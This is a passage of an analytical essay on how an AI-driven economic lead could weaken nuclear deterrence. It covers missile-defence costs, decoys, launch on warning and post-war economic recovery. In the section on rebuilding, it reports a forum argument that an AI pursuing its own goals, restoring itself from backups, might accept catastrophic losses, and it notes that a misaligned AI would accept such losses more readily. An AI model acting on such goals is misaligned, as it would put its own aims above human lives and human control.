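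For an attack of 300 warheads, that still means two or three explosions on average, and about a 9 percent chance that none gets through. Raising that chance to 90 percent would require each layer to stop about 93 percent of the warheads that reached it. The American Physical Society says a single warhead over a major city could kill a million people and reduce 100 square miles to rubble. A country defending its cities therefore needs to stop nearly every warhead, while saving half might be enough if it were defending missile silos.

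Success against conventional rockets is weak evidence that a defence would be adequate against nuclear weapons. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome: A Scientific Assessment*, Israel's Iron Dome reportedly disables 80 to 90 percent of its short-range targets. That saves many lives when the rockets carry conventional explosives, but at the same rate, 30 to 60 of 300 nuclear warheads would get through.

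Layers may also fail together. In the vacuum of space, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead, so one good decoy design could fool every interceptor that attacks during the middle of the flight. If decoys defeated one of the three layers completely, leakage would rise from 0.8 percent to 4 percent, or 12 warheads out of 300. Balloons are cheap, and buying more interceptors of the same kind would help only if the leader could afford to shoot at every one.

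Boost-phase interceptors avoid the decoys if they reach the missile before it releases them. But hitting the booster doesn't necessarily destroy the warheads. Lair and colleagues warn that the warheads could fly on and land short of their targets, possibly in an allied country or another populated area.

Their calculation for Russia's new Sarmat missile is an example of how a defence can look cheap if it lets warheads through. They find that about 2,650 interceptors could engage the 34 missiles in one Russian field for an initial $11 billion, compared with $118 billion for Hami. But this allows the interceptors to arrive up to 100 seconds after the engines stop. By then each Sarmat, which may carry ten warheads, would have released most of them.

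### Golden Dome

The United States is again trying to build a missile shield. In January 2025 President Trump ordered work on Golden Dome, which would have interceptors in orbit as well as on the ground. He first estimated its cost at $175 billion. MeriTalk's *Sen King* reports that General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, raised the figure to $185 billion in March 2026 and said he expected to finish by 2035, seven years later than planned.

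In May 2026 the independent Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system that met Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. According to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, this includes $743 billion for 7,800 interceptors in orbit, which cost $22 million each and would be replaced every five years. They could engage only ten missiles at a time, with two shots at each. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* describes another layer of the plan, with 60 ground-based interceptors at each of three sites.

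The first 7,800 satellites would cost about $17 billion for each missile they could engage, or 860 times the price of a $20 million missile. Over 20 years the cost rises to $74 billion, or 3,700 times the missile's price, not counting the missile's upkeep. Cheaper launches would barely change this, because the Congressional Budget Office already assumes a price of $500 a kilogram, and launches make up less than 5 percent of the cost. Any large saving would have to come from the satellites themselves, which Pimpale expects AI to help make cheaper.

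The two official figures describe different systems. At a Senate hearing on 29 September 2026, David Mosher of the Congressional Budget Office said his office had not estimated the cost of the Pentagon's design because the details remain largely classified. A smaller system could cost less. NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) reported that Guetlein told legislators outside groups simply multiply the cost of older systems. He may be right that new companies can build interceptors more cheaply, but nobody can check this until those companies have produced some.

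The Congressional Budget Office says Russia or China could overwhelm even the expensive version with the forces they already have. A nearly perfect defence might cost more. Wilkins (2026), in *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome*, cites an estimate from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research group, that a constellation of up to 85,400 interceptors would cost as much as $6 trillion.

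Orbital interceptors are still at the prototype stage. According to Finance.ua's *«Золотий купол» Трампа — трильйонна ставка на технології, яких ще не існує*, the Pentagon has committed $3.2 billion to prototypes, and the 12 companies, including SpaceX and Lockheed Martin, plan to test them in space in 2027. Preliminary estimates are that each interceptor would cost $5 million to $20 million in mass production. Guetlein has said there will be no further contracts if the companies can't make the technology cheaper. The sensors and communications are further along, and La Nación's *Estados Unidos lo reveló en 2025* reports two SpaceX contracts for them, together worth about $6.5 billion.

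At these prices, if the cost rose in proportion to the number of missiles, a defence able to engage 300 at once would cost about $1.1 trillion a year, or roughly 3.5 percent of current American output. In an economy ten times as large, that would be about a third of 1 percent. A country with such a lead could afford a defence against the missiles its rival has today, though not necessarily against those the rival would build in response.

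### When the lagging state's costs fall too

Pimpale's example assumes that only the leader's costs fall. If both sides' costs fell tenfold, the ratio between them would not change. If the interceptor fell from $10 million to $100,000 while the missile fell from $1 million to the same price, the leader would lose the tenfold advantage it has in the example.

The lagging state's costs probably wouldn't stay fixed for long. Missiles and interceptors use similar engines, electronics and guidance equipment, so many of the same improvements would apply to both. Pimpale himself expects Russia to use freely available AI models several years behind the best. If AI halved the cost of both weapons every year, and the lagging state got each improvement three years late, the leader's costs would always be an eighth of what they would be with its rival's technology. That would reduce a cost ratio of 10:1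 to 1.25:1, but a ratio of 500:1 would still be about 60:1.

| Delay before the lagging state's costs fall | Ratio that starts at 10 to 1 | Ratio that starts at 500 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 6.7 to 1 | 330 to 1 |
| 3 years | 1.25 to 1 | 63 to 1 |
| 5 years | 0.3 to 1 | 16 to 1 |

Pimpale estimates that the United States currently leads China in AI by seven months. With a lead that short, cheaper production would help the leader little, so it would have to rely mainly on outspending its rival. After five years, a leader with an economy fifty times the size of its rival's could overcome even the worse starting ratio by spending about 0.3 percent of its output for each 1 percent of output its rival spent.

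The lagging state also has the easier engineering problem. An interceptor must hit a fast-moving object within minutes, while a missile aimed at a city can miss by half a mile and still destroy much of it. Lair and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use up the interceptors by building cheap, unarmed missiles with crude guidance. The leader would find it very hard to tell these from armed missiles during the boost phase. If a dummy cost $2 million and drew as many interceptors as a $20 million missile, the cost ratio would be ten times worse for the leader.

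Warheads may be harder to make cheaply because they need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which AI can't produce without physical plants. But the lagging state already has warheads, and it could deliver some by sea or at low altitude, where interceptors built to hit missiles in space couldn't reach them.

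## How a lagging state can restore its deterrent, and how long it has

While the leader builds sensors and interceptors, the lagging state can build more weapons, hide them better, launch them sooner or find a way around the leader's defences. Whether these measures save its deterrent depends partly on which side finishes first.

Suppose the leader needs b years to build forces that could disarm the lagging state. The lagging state takes n years to notice and choose a response, and r years to carry it out. It is then vulnerable for

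n + r − b

years, and if the answer is zero or less, the repair is ready in time. Pimpale estimated that a country with a sufficient AI lead could be ready to strike in two to five years. If the lagging state takes one year to choose a response and four to build more missiles, it is vulnerable for three years if the leader needs two, and never if the leader needs five.

A lagging state may survive a short period of vulnerability, because the leader might not trust its own forces enough to use them. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that this doubt gives the lagging state time to repair its deterrent, and that the repairs create more doubt and so give it more time. But the extra time is of little use to a state that can't develop or use advanced AI, and the essay predicts that such a state will eventually lose even if it has nuclear weapons.

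### More warheads and launchers

China's build-up shows how quickly a state can enlarge a small arsenal. The Pentagon estimated China's stockpile in the low 200s of warheads in 2020 and at more than 600 in 2024 (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, 2026). It has reported slower production recently, but still expects more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

In March 2020 China also began building 320 missile silos across three fields in its northern deserts. The Pentagon thinks China had loaded more than 100 of them by late 2025. The empty silos are useful too if an attacker can't tell which ones hold missiles. At two warheads per silo, the attacker would need 640 warheads to hit them all, but only a little over 200 if it knew which were loaded.

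Money alone could not solve some of China's difficulties. American intelligence reported in early 2024 that corruption had left some silos with lids that didn't work properly. That spring, satellite images showed covers over more than 30 silos in one field, and Kristensen and colleagues think crews were probably repairing or replacing the lids. A government could therefore believe it had restored its deterrent when many of its new missiles could not launch.

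China probably has enough plutonium and highly enriched uranium for about 1,000 warheads, but it would have to produce more to build a much larger arsenal. The first of two reactors that could supply plutonium started running at low power in mid-2023. At the beginning of 2026, it was still unclear whether the reactor was generating electricity for the grid.

Analysts disagree about why China is expanding its arsenal. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Cheng, 2025) reviews explanations including American missile defences, a possible war over Taiwan and Xi Jinping's ambition to increase China's power. The build-up is therefore better evidence of how fast a state can add weapons than of how reliably it responds to a threat to its deterrent.

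### Decoys and deception

Decoys are usually cheaper than missiles, and a state can make them sooner. Suppose the lagging state has 100 mobile launchers and 900 identical-looking decoys, and the leader has 600 weapons, each of which destroys its target. On average, 40 real launchers survive. If the leader learns to recognise nine decoys in ten, only 190 possible targets remain, and it can hit them all. But if it also mistakes 2 percent of the real launchers for decoys, two still survive.

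A richer leading state can buy more weapons and attack every decoy, but it can't so easily correct mistakes in telling decoys from real launchers, because any rule strict enough to exclude most decoys may also exclude a few launchers.

An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point argues that advanced AI could help militaries hide their own forces as much as find the enemy's. In Ukraine, both armies use many decoys that imitate the appearance, radar reflection and heat of real equipment, so that the enemy wastes ammunition on them. With better AI, underwater drones could imitate missile submarines and adjust their signatures as they moved. Hackers could insert false images into satellite feeds. According to the essay, any decisive lead in this contest is likely to be brief and hard to recognise at the time.

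That conclusion depends on AI spreading quickly. A state can test a decoy by checking whether its own AI can tell it from the real thing, but if the leader's AI is far better, it may detect a difference that the lagging state's engineers never thought to hide. New kinds of sensor also make decoys more expensive. A small drone can play recordings of a submarine's engines, but the magnetic disturbance of a huge steel hull would be harder to reproduce.

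The lagging state could also move its forces somewhere the leader can't easily follow. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon relays a suggestion that Russia could put missile submarines in Lake Baikal and China in Lake Qinghai, out of reach of enemy navies. Baikal is only about 12,000 square miles, so about 150 sensors with a five-mile range could cover it, but the leader would have to get them deep inside Russia.

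### Launching before the attack arrives

A state that can't protect its silos can adopt launch on warning, as Russia and the United States have, and be ready to fire its missiles before the enemy's warheads land. Such a launch would send the whole force at once, which is the hardest attack for the leader's interceptors in orbit to stop. The policy requires satellites, radars and training, but no additional missiles.

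Cheng thinks China is probably adopting its own version of launch on warning, which it calls early warning counterstrike. The Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* describes a December 2025 Pentagon report revealing that China had test-launched several intercontinental missiles in quick succession a year earlier. In a 2021 exercise, a Chinese missile battalion learned that an enemy strike would "kill" it in five minutes. Its commander ordered an immediate launch instead of the usual evacuation.

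Kristensen and colleagues caution that China may only want to be able to disperse and fire its missiles quickly in a crisis, rather than to launch them on warning. As long as China keeps nearly all its warheads in storage, most of the force can't respond to a surprise attack within minutes, however good its satellites are.

The main danger is a false alarm. In 1983 the Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a malfunction and did not report an attack to his superiors. Cheng quotes an estimate that Chinese leaders would have a couple of minutes to make a similar judgement.

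The chance that an alarm is real depends on how likely an attack was before it sounded. Suppose that in an ordinary year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a real attack and a 1 in 100 chance of a convincing false alarm. Only about one alarm in eleven would then be real. If a crisis raised the chance of attack to 5 in 100, five alarms in six would be real, but a government that launched at every alarm would still start a nuclear war by mistake on one alarm in six.

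### Automatic and delegated retaliation

Launching quickly doesn't help if the attacker first kills the state's leaders or cuts their communications. The state can prepare for this by letting local commanders decide to launch, or by building a machine that gives the order.

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system combined automated steps with delegated launch authority, according to most of the accounts that Michael Horowitz reviews in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). If Perimeter detected a nuclear attack, it contacted the General Staff. If nobody answered, it passed launch authority to local commanders and fired rockets that broadcast the order. Historians disagree about whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it, but Russia reportedly still has it. North Korea declared in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately"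 if an attack endangered its command system.

Horowitz argues that a state is more likely to take such risks if it doubts that its weapons would survive an attack. He mentions North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as the countries most likely to be tempted. AI could make automation more attractive and encourage people to trust it too much. In one experiment he cites, people monitoring a system with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people without one. They missed events that the aid did not flag, and followed its advice even when their training and other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. An AI that detects nuclear attacks would have an additional problem, because its developers would have to train it mostly on simulations.

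Horowitz acknowledges there is little direct evidence about how governments will use AI in nuclear forces. Armed forces want reliable weapons and don't like to give up control of them. Faster detection could give leaders more time to think. Dictators might like automation because a machine can't refuse an order, but they also fear losing control. Xi has repeatedly purged the commanders of China's missile force, and Cheng expects him to be reluctant to let officers launch on their own authority.

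If Horowitz is right, a leader that weakens a rival's deterrent might reduce the number of missiles that would survive its attack, but also make the rival more likely to launch its whole arsenal by accident. An agreement to keep humans in control of launches could reduce that risk, but Horowitz notes that states with vulnerable forces may be the least willing to sign.

### Avoiding the missile shield

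A missile shield cannot stop a weapon that travels underwater. Russia's Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo with a reported range of 10,000 kilometres and maximum depth of 1,000 metres. Fearon says that Russia's worries about American missile defence and the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty appear to have contributed to its development. Even at its highest claimed speed of about 185 kilometres an hour, Poseidon would take more than two days to travel its full range, so it is better suited to retaliation than to a surprise attack.

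Russia's Poseidon programme has moved slowly. *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (Nilsen, 2026) reports that Russia began building the Khabarovsk, the first submarine of a class designed to carry Poseidon, in July 2014 and planned to put it into service in 2020. The shipyard did not launch it until November 2025, and it first went to sea in August 2026. El Cronista's *Russia moves forward with tests of the Khabarovsk submarine* reports that the Russian navy has not yet accepted it. Vladimir Putin claimed in October 2025 that a submarine had launched a Poseidon and that the weapon's reactor had then run for a time.

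Russia plans three Khabarovsk-class submarines, each reportedly able to carry six Poseidons, for a total of 18. That might be enough to deter an attack, and Poseidon gets around a missile shield. But the leading state could still track the submarines, and it would have only three to follow.

Fearon mentions two other ways to avoid the shield: missiles that change course unpredictably, and weapons that a state hides in advance near or inside the enemy's territory. Hiding weapons there would be extremely dangerous, because the enemy might find one and treat it as the start of a war. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* adds that a desperate state might threaten to release an engineered disease, or to set off a bomb on its own soil that would spread radioactive fallout far beyond its borders. Either act would be hard to block, but it would probably kill many of the state's own people.

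### How the timetables compare

The next table compares some of these programmes with Golden Dome. The last column shows how much an economy that doubled every year would grow in the same time.

| Programme | Period | Years | Growth of an economy that doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Dome, original plan | January 2025 to 2028 | about 3 | 8 times |
| China triples its warheads | 2020 to 2024 | about 4 | 16 times |
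| China builds its silo fields and loads about a third of the silos | March 2020 to December 2025 | 5.8 | 54 times |
| Golden Dome, current plan | January 2025 to 2035 | about 10 | 1,000 times |
| Russia gets the Khabarovsk to sea | July 2014 to August 2026 | 12 | 4,000 times |

At today's pace, China could enlarge its arsenal well before the United States finished Golden Dome. But suppose the two economies started out equal, and the American one then doubled every year while China's didn't grow. By the time China had loaded a third of its new silos, the American economy would be more than fifty times the size of China's. A state that waited for a weapon like Poseidon would fall even further behind.

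The lagging state would probably have more time at first than the table suggests. Binder expects the first doubling of industrial production to take several years, even with very capable AI. That is about as long as China took to triple its warheads.

The lagging state would have less time later, because the leader would complete its projects faster. An economy can double in a year only if it can build most kinds of factory in about a year. Testing could still delay a missile shield, but a ten-year schedule based on today's industry would be unreliable. A lagging state that had not automated its own industry would still take years to build a submarine.

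The lagging state therefore has good reason to start its slowest repairs before it knows whether the leader will pull far ahead. If it waits, it may have to rely on quick measures. Decoys and more frequent movement are fairly safe. A state that already has warning satellites and armed missiles may also be able to quickly start launching on warning or letting local commanders fire, but both make an accidental war more likely.

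### China, Russia and the smaller nuclear states

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts how three groups of countries would fare against an American AI lead. It predicts that China would keep its deterrent because its own AI industry could automate its factories, design new weapons and protect its leaders from manipulation.

This seems the best supported of the three predictions. Pimpale estimates that China is only seven months behind the United States in AI, and China has recently shown that it can build silos and warheads quickly. Kristensen and colleagues think even a large nuclear power could not prevent all Chinese retaliation, because China can spread its launchers among tunnels across vast mountain ranges. They also expect any attack to follow a period of tension in which China could fit its warheads to its missiles.

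The prediction is much weaker if growth is extremely fast. If economies doubled every month, a seven-month delay would leave China with less than a hundredth of the leader's output. China could also fall further behind if export controls deprived it of advanced chips.

The essay predicts that the United States would outlast Russia, which it says has almost no ability to compete in AI. Unless a country such as China supplied Russia with models and computing power, its economy and conventional forces would become obsolete, and the United States could wait for it to collapse politically, as the Soviet Union did.

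The Soviet case is weak evidence that an economic lead defeats a deterrent, because Russia kept a large arsenal after the Soviet state collapsed in 1991. Russia would also need fewer urgent repairs than a state with a small arsenal, though the twelve years it took to get the submarine Khabarovsk to sea suggest that it would make them slowly. China might help Russia, because the United States could concentrate its forces on China if it no longer feared Russia. The essay is probably right that Russia would lose influence, but it gives little reason to think that Russia would soon lose its ability to retaliate.

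According to the essay, the other nuclear states are the most exposed, because they have fewer warheads, fewer ways to deliver them and, in most cases, greater economic dependence on larger countries. The missile defence figures partly support this. At Starlink's cost per tonne, enough orbital interceptors to stop ten North Korean solid-fuel missiles would cost about $65 billion, or about 0.2 percent of one year's American output. A leading state with a much larger economy could easily afford that.

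The smaller nuclear states differ a great deal. An attacker that could destroy almost all of North Korea's missiles might still fail against Britain, which always has a submarine at sea. North Korea can threaten South Korean cities with weapons that missile defenses protecting the United States wouldn't stop. Whether that threat deterred the leading state would depend on how much it cared about South Korea.

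The essay's prediction is most convincing for a state with few nuclear weapons, none of them safely at sea, and little AI of its own. North Korea fits this description best, and Pakistan partly does.

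## Whether growth changes how much damage the leader would accept

Suppose the leader has built its sensors and interceptors, the lagging state has restored its deterrent as far as it can, and 40 of the lagging state's warheads would still get through. Whether 40 are enough to deter the leader depends on what damage it considers unacceptable, meaning losses that no gain from attacking would justify. A country that could rebuild in a few years might risk more destruction than one that would need generations. If growth lets the leader rebuild faster, it could therefore weaken the deterrent even if the same number of warheads would get through.

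### How Cold War planners set the limit

Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, tried to quantify unacceptable damage. His "assured destruction" standard required that American forces be able to absorb a Soviet attack and then destroy 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and 50 percent of Soviet industry. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* gives the Pentagon's estimate that 100 one-megaton warheads would kill about 37 million people, or 15 percent of the population, and destroy 59 percent of industry. Two hundred would kill 21 percent and destroy 72 percent, and more warheads would add little damage for their cost.

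The standard kept changing. *Deterrence via Intentional Civilian Targeting* (Payne, 2023) quotes McNamara giving the example of destroying 30 percent of the population, half of industry and 150 cities, and in 1964 giving figures of 25 percent of the population and more than two thirds of industry. According to *In the Shadow of MAD*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, McNamara wanted a ceiling on the size of American forces, and he and his staff made some arbitrary assumptions to arrive at one.

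*Unacceptable Damage* (Ainslie, 2013) uses government archives to trace how British planners, who had far fewer weapons, chose their targets. In 1959 officials considered threatening 40 Soviet cities, which would have taken 44 one-megaton warheads and killed 38 million people. The chairman of their study group thought 40 excessive and proposed ten. The air force thought ten too few, the Treasury wanted a low number to save money, and ministers settled on 15. Michael Quinlan, a senior defence official, later wrote that planners mostly assessed what a force could do and then considered whether that was enough.

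Some people thought far less destruction would deter. David Owen, Britain's foreign secretary in the late 1970s, proposed a standard of one million dead, which Quinlan considered about ten times too low. Many British officials believed that no sensible Soviet government would trade Moscow for any amount of territory. American estimates varied just as widely. Brookings' *How Much Was Enough* lists an admiral's 1957 estimate that 232 warheads could destroy the Soviet Union, and a post-Cold War report that recommended keeping about 5,000. Payne (2012) criticised the whole method for making a very difficult question seem to have a precise answer.

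If Owen was right, 40 warheads would be far more than enough to deter a leader, since one over a major city could kill a million people. Growth would have to enormously increase the damage the leader would accept before 40 stopped being enough. If McNamara was right, 40 might be too few even without growth.

American planners also came to measure damage by how long it would last. A 1964 review of the American war plan included an option to end the Soviet Union's status as a major industrial power (National Security Archive, *U.S. Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction of China and Soviet Union*, 2018). By 1978, slowing Soviet recovery was the plan's highest priority. *Nuclear Targeting Policy Review* (Brown, 1978), a Pentagon study sent to President Carter, questioned this aim. The planned attacks would certainly cut Soviet output sharply, but the Pentagon did not know whether they would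 delay recovery in the long term, or whether threatening to do so was the best deterrent. If a leader judges damage by the delay it causes, faster growth directly reduces the damage.

### An economy that could rebuild itself

The argument that automation would make a country less afraid of retaliation comes mostly from forum discussions and has no body of research behind it. A commenter on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argued that a country can spread out its AI hardware and restore destroyed AIs from backups. An AI fighting for its own goals might then accept losing 99 percent of its side if the enemy lost everything, because the remaining 1 percent could rebuild without opposition.

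If growth resumes at once, an economy left with a fraction s of its capital needs log₂(1/s) doublings to return to its earlier size. After losing 90 percent of its capital, it needs about 3.3 doublings.

| Capital destroyed | Doubling every month | Doubling every year | Doubling every two years | Growing 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 month | 1 year | 2 years | 23 years |
| 90% | 3.3 months | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 78 years |
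| 99% | 6.6 months | 6.6 years | 13 years | 156 years |

By these figures, a leader whose economy doubled every year would lose only a year of growth if half its industry were destroyed, as McNamara's standard required.

The last column probably exaggerates the contrast, because damaged economies can grow unusually fast while they rebuild. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn observed that the Soviet Union lost a third of its wealth in the Second World War and rebuilt it in six years (in *Herman Kahn*, Wohlstetter's 2010 digest of his writings). That is growth of about 7 percent a year, and at that rate an economy would recover from a 90 percent loss in 34 years. An automated economy would still recover ten times faster.

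Growth could also reduce the share of industry that a given number of warheads destroys. Leitenberg (2026), in *US Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, notes that estimates of catastrophic damage treat cities and infrastructure as immobile and the number of targets as roughly constant. Suppose the leader has 200 equally valuable industrial sites and each warhead can destroy one. Forty warheads could then destroy a fifth of its industry. If the leader expanded its industry tenfold by building 1,800 more sites of the same size, the same warheads could destroy only a fiftieth, but if it enlarged the original 200 sites instead, they could still destroy a fifth.

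Automation might help most with the problems that once made planners doubt that a country could recover from a nuclear attack. In *The Effects of Nuclear War*, reproduced by Atomic Archive, the US Office of Technology Assessment expected the worst difficulties after a large attack to be organisational. People would hesitate to leave their homes unguarded to go to work, money might lose its value, and nobody would know who owned the surviving factories. The country would also have lost many of its scientists and managers. Robots don't need wages or housing, and a copied AI could replace much of the lost expertise. The leader would still need a working government or some other way to coordinate the machines.

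Some forum users expect the leader to move most of its industry into space, where an attack on its territory would barely affect production. A missile would take days to reach a factory on the Moon, leaving plenty of time to intercept it. Anti-satellite weapons could more easily reach factories in low orbit. Either way, the protection would come late, because the leader would first have to build a large enough industry on Earth to launch and supply the one in space. Until the industry in space could make its own chips and spare parts, an attack on Earth could shut it down too.

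Even if the leader's economy recovered its old size, the country might lose its lead. Suppose a neutral country had a fifth of the leader's output and both doubled every year. If the leader lost 90 percent of its output in a war, the neutral country would then be twice as large, and would stay so if both kept growing at the same rate. The loss would be worse if, as Tom Davidson argues, larger economies grow faster. In the earlier example of his equation, the leader reached 600 units after 15 years. Losing 90 percent would return it to 60 units and cut its growth rate from 60 percent to 6 percent, so recovery would take another 15 years.

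British intelligence officials similarly judged in 1962 that losing 20 major cities would be an unacceptable blow to the Soviet Union. They thought losing just its five largest might be enough, because that would put the country at an unacceptable disadvantage to the United States. A leader with a strong third country to worry about therefore has more reason for caution than one whose only serious rival is the country it plans to attack.

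### Why the rebuilding might stall

The recovery times in the table assume that every part of the economy starts growing again immediately. A well-known American model from the Stanford Research Institute made a similar assumption. It predicted in 1973 that the economy would fully recover within 15 years of an attack using either 4 or 20 percent of the Soviet arsenal. Sastry, Romm and Tsipis (1987), in *Nuclear Crash*, pointed out that the modellers had built steady recovery into the model. After a simulated attack on oil refineries, output fell to 22 percent of its earlier level in the second year, then jumped to 61 percent in the third. The modellers had assumed that replacing capital took two years, so nearly all the refineries came back at once, even though rebuilding them would have required fuel that the country no longer had.

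Sastry and colleagues instead used a model developed for the Federal Emergency Management Agency, in which shortages in one industry could hold back others. They looked for the smallest attack that would cause a lasting collapse, concentrating on strikes against ports, refineries and fuel stores. In the model, as little as 1 to 2 percent of the Soviet arsenal could stop the economy recovering for decades, partly because extracting fuel takes fuel, so production can fall too low to restart. They chose assumptions that favoured recovery, but warned that their results were suggestive rather than definitive.

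Other Cold War researchers were more hopeful. Hirshleifer (1965), in *Economic Recovery*, concluded that history gave no reason for pessimism about eventual recovery. Winter (1963), in *Economic Viability After Thermonuclear War*, thought that a working economy would become unlikely above some level of attack unless the country had prepared. *Recovery from Nuclear Attack* concluded that years of research had found no single factor that would rule out recovery, but that nobody could prove recovery would happen.

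An automated economy could have bottlenecks as serious as fuel. It would need chips to run the robots that build chip factories, and electricity to run both. Large data centres and power plants are easy to find and cannot move. A backup copy of an AI might survive in a vault, but it would need chips to run. An economy that doubled every year would recover from a 90 percent loss in 3.3 years. If the attack destroyed every advanced chip factory, and growth could not resume until the first replacement was built five years later, recovery would take 8.3 years. Nuclear explosions also produce an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics over a wide area. Sastry and colleagues left this out of their model because they could not estimate its effects reliably, but they expected it to devastate computers.

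The leader could store spare chips underground and build more, smaller factories. A very rich country could easily afford this, though the duplication would slow its growth somewhat. It would also have to do this before the war. A country that concentrated its computing in a few enormous sites because they were cheaper to run might be more vulnerable to 40 warheads than it was before it automated.

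### People and cities

McNamara's standard covered losses of both industry and population, and rapid growth would help a country recover from the first much more than the second. If the leader's industry doubled every year, it could lose half of that industry and regain it in a year. If it also lost a quarter of its people, its population would take 29 years to recover even if it grew by 1 percent a year, which is fast for a rich country. Robots could rebuild houses and roads quickly, but neither they nor population growth could bring back the people who had died or the communities they had belonged to.

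Wealth could protect some of these people. The Pentagon put Soviet deaths at tens of millions or more without civil defence, and the study that Brown sent to Carter found that civil defence could significantly reduce them. A leader with enough construction robots could build shelters for everyone. But people would have to reach them in time, and moving the whole population during a crisis might convince the lagging state that an attack was coming. British planners also considered exploding their warheads at ground level to produce enough fallout to kill people after they left their shelters.

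Moving people off the planet would protect far fewer. If a million Americans lived in space, more than 99 percent of the US population would still be on Earth.

Richer people also tend to pay more to reduce their risk of dying. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death might pay $10,000 if their income rose tenfold. This wouldn't make the leader more cautious if the value of what it hoped to win also rose tenfold. But people who already have most of what they want probably gain little from their government winning another dispute, and they would still be risking their lives.

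Kahn thought wealth would make a country more cautious only if its people shared in it. He warned that a country could have a large total output but remain poor per person, and so keep the attitudes of a state with little to lose. An automated economy could have a similar problem even with very high output per person, if a small group owned the machines and most people got little from them.

### Whose losses count

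Growth therefore reduces the industrial part of the damage much more than the human part, and the importance of the human part depends on how much the leader's rulers care about the people. Suppose the two parts are equal for the leader whose critical risk of nuclear war was 9 percent. If growth made the industrial loss negligible, its critical risk would rise to 17 percent. If its rulers also cared only a tenth as much about the people, the critical risk would rise to 67 percent.

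*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* makes a similar distinction in a reply to the comment about backups. It argues that a democratic United States would not use new AI-enabled weapons to overpower China unless it was almost certain of avoiding a catastrophic response. An authoritarian government, it adds, would have fewer qualms about accepting such losses, and a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with those of the people it is supposed to serve) would have fewer still.

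These claims are plausible but too simple. Voters can punish a government for risking their lives only if they know about the risk and survive it. Dictators can ignore voters, but they still rely on soldiers, officials and a capital city, and losing these might bring down the regime even if the ruler survived. Automation could weaken this restraint. Today even a brutal ruler needs people to work and fight. If machines did both jobs, and the ruler had a safe shelter, the deaths of millions of civilians would threaten the regime much less.

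The essayist also worries about this incentive, but thinks such rulers would be more likely to seize resources or push harder in negotiations, accepting a higher risk of war each time, than to start a nuclear war on purpose. This seems right, because a ruler who cares little about civilians may still prefer to avoid a war that would destroy much of the country.

A lagging state could respond by threatening what those rulers do value. Ainslie records that in 1979 Francis Pym, Britain's defence minister, argued that a force able to destroy command centres would deter the Soviet Union better than one that could threaten only its people. A British report of 1972 had suggested inferring what a government values from what it defends. The Soviet Union had put its missile defences around Moscow. If a leader protected its data centres and bunkers better than its cities, its rival could similarly infer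 that the leader's rulers valued those sites more.

Destroying such targets takes better weapons than destroying cities does. In 1981 Britain's chief defence scientist said that destroying a command bunker would take four warheads from the Trident C4 missile, but only one from the more accurate D5. With 40 warheads as accurate as the C4's, the lagging state could destroy ten bunkers if it knew where they were and they were not too deep.

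## Pressure and conflict below the nuclear threshold

A leading state that can't safely invade a lagging one could still attack its outlying islands with drones, disrupt its trade with naval forces and hack its factories. Nuclear weapons deter such attacks only if the leading state fears that the attacks could escalate to nuclear war.

### The stability-instability paradox

In a 1965 essay, *The Balance of Power and the Balance of Terror*, the political scientist Glenn Snyder argued that a stable nuclear balance can make smaller wars more likely. If each side is sure that the other won't start a nuclear war, neither has much reason to fear that a border war will become one, and the side with the stronger army can use its advantage. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox. If Snyder was right, the value of a growth lead in small conflicts would be greatest when both sides'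 nuclear arsenals are secure.

Robert Jervis also wrote about the paradox in the 1980s but ultimately doubted it would hold. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021) point out in *No paradox here* that he thought an attacker could never be sure the situation would stay under control. Kenneth Waltz, quoted in *Threading the Needle* (2025), saw no use in fighting above the level of a tripwire, a small force whose defeat would set off a wider war.

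Snyder's argument holds if governments control every step of a war, since neither would choose its own destruction. Jervis's holds if a war can partly escape their control, for example because a commander misreads an attack or a warning system fails. The leader in the earlier crisis example would gain 10 from winning and lose 100 in a nuclear war. If it fights a border war that it is sure to win unless the war turns nuclear, it gains 9.9 on average when the chance of nuclear war is 1 in 1,000, but loses 1 on average when the chance is 1 in 10.

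Governments can also raise this risk on purpose. During the Cold War, NATO expected the Soviet Union to have the stronger army in Europe, so its planners wanted any war there to risk becoming nuclear. They avoided the word "destabilize" and spoke of "coupling" a conventional war to a global nuclear one (Trager 2024, *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*). A lagging state could similarly raise the risk by keeping nuclear weapons close to a disputed border, but it would face the same danger of accidents as the leader.

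### What the statistics can tell us

Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, tested the stability-instability paradox by comparing every pair of countries in the world, separating wars from lesser disputes. When both countries had nuclear weapons, war was much less likely, but they took more risks in lesser disputes, as the paradox predicts. When only one had them, both wars and lesser disputes were more likely.

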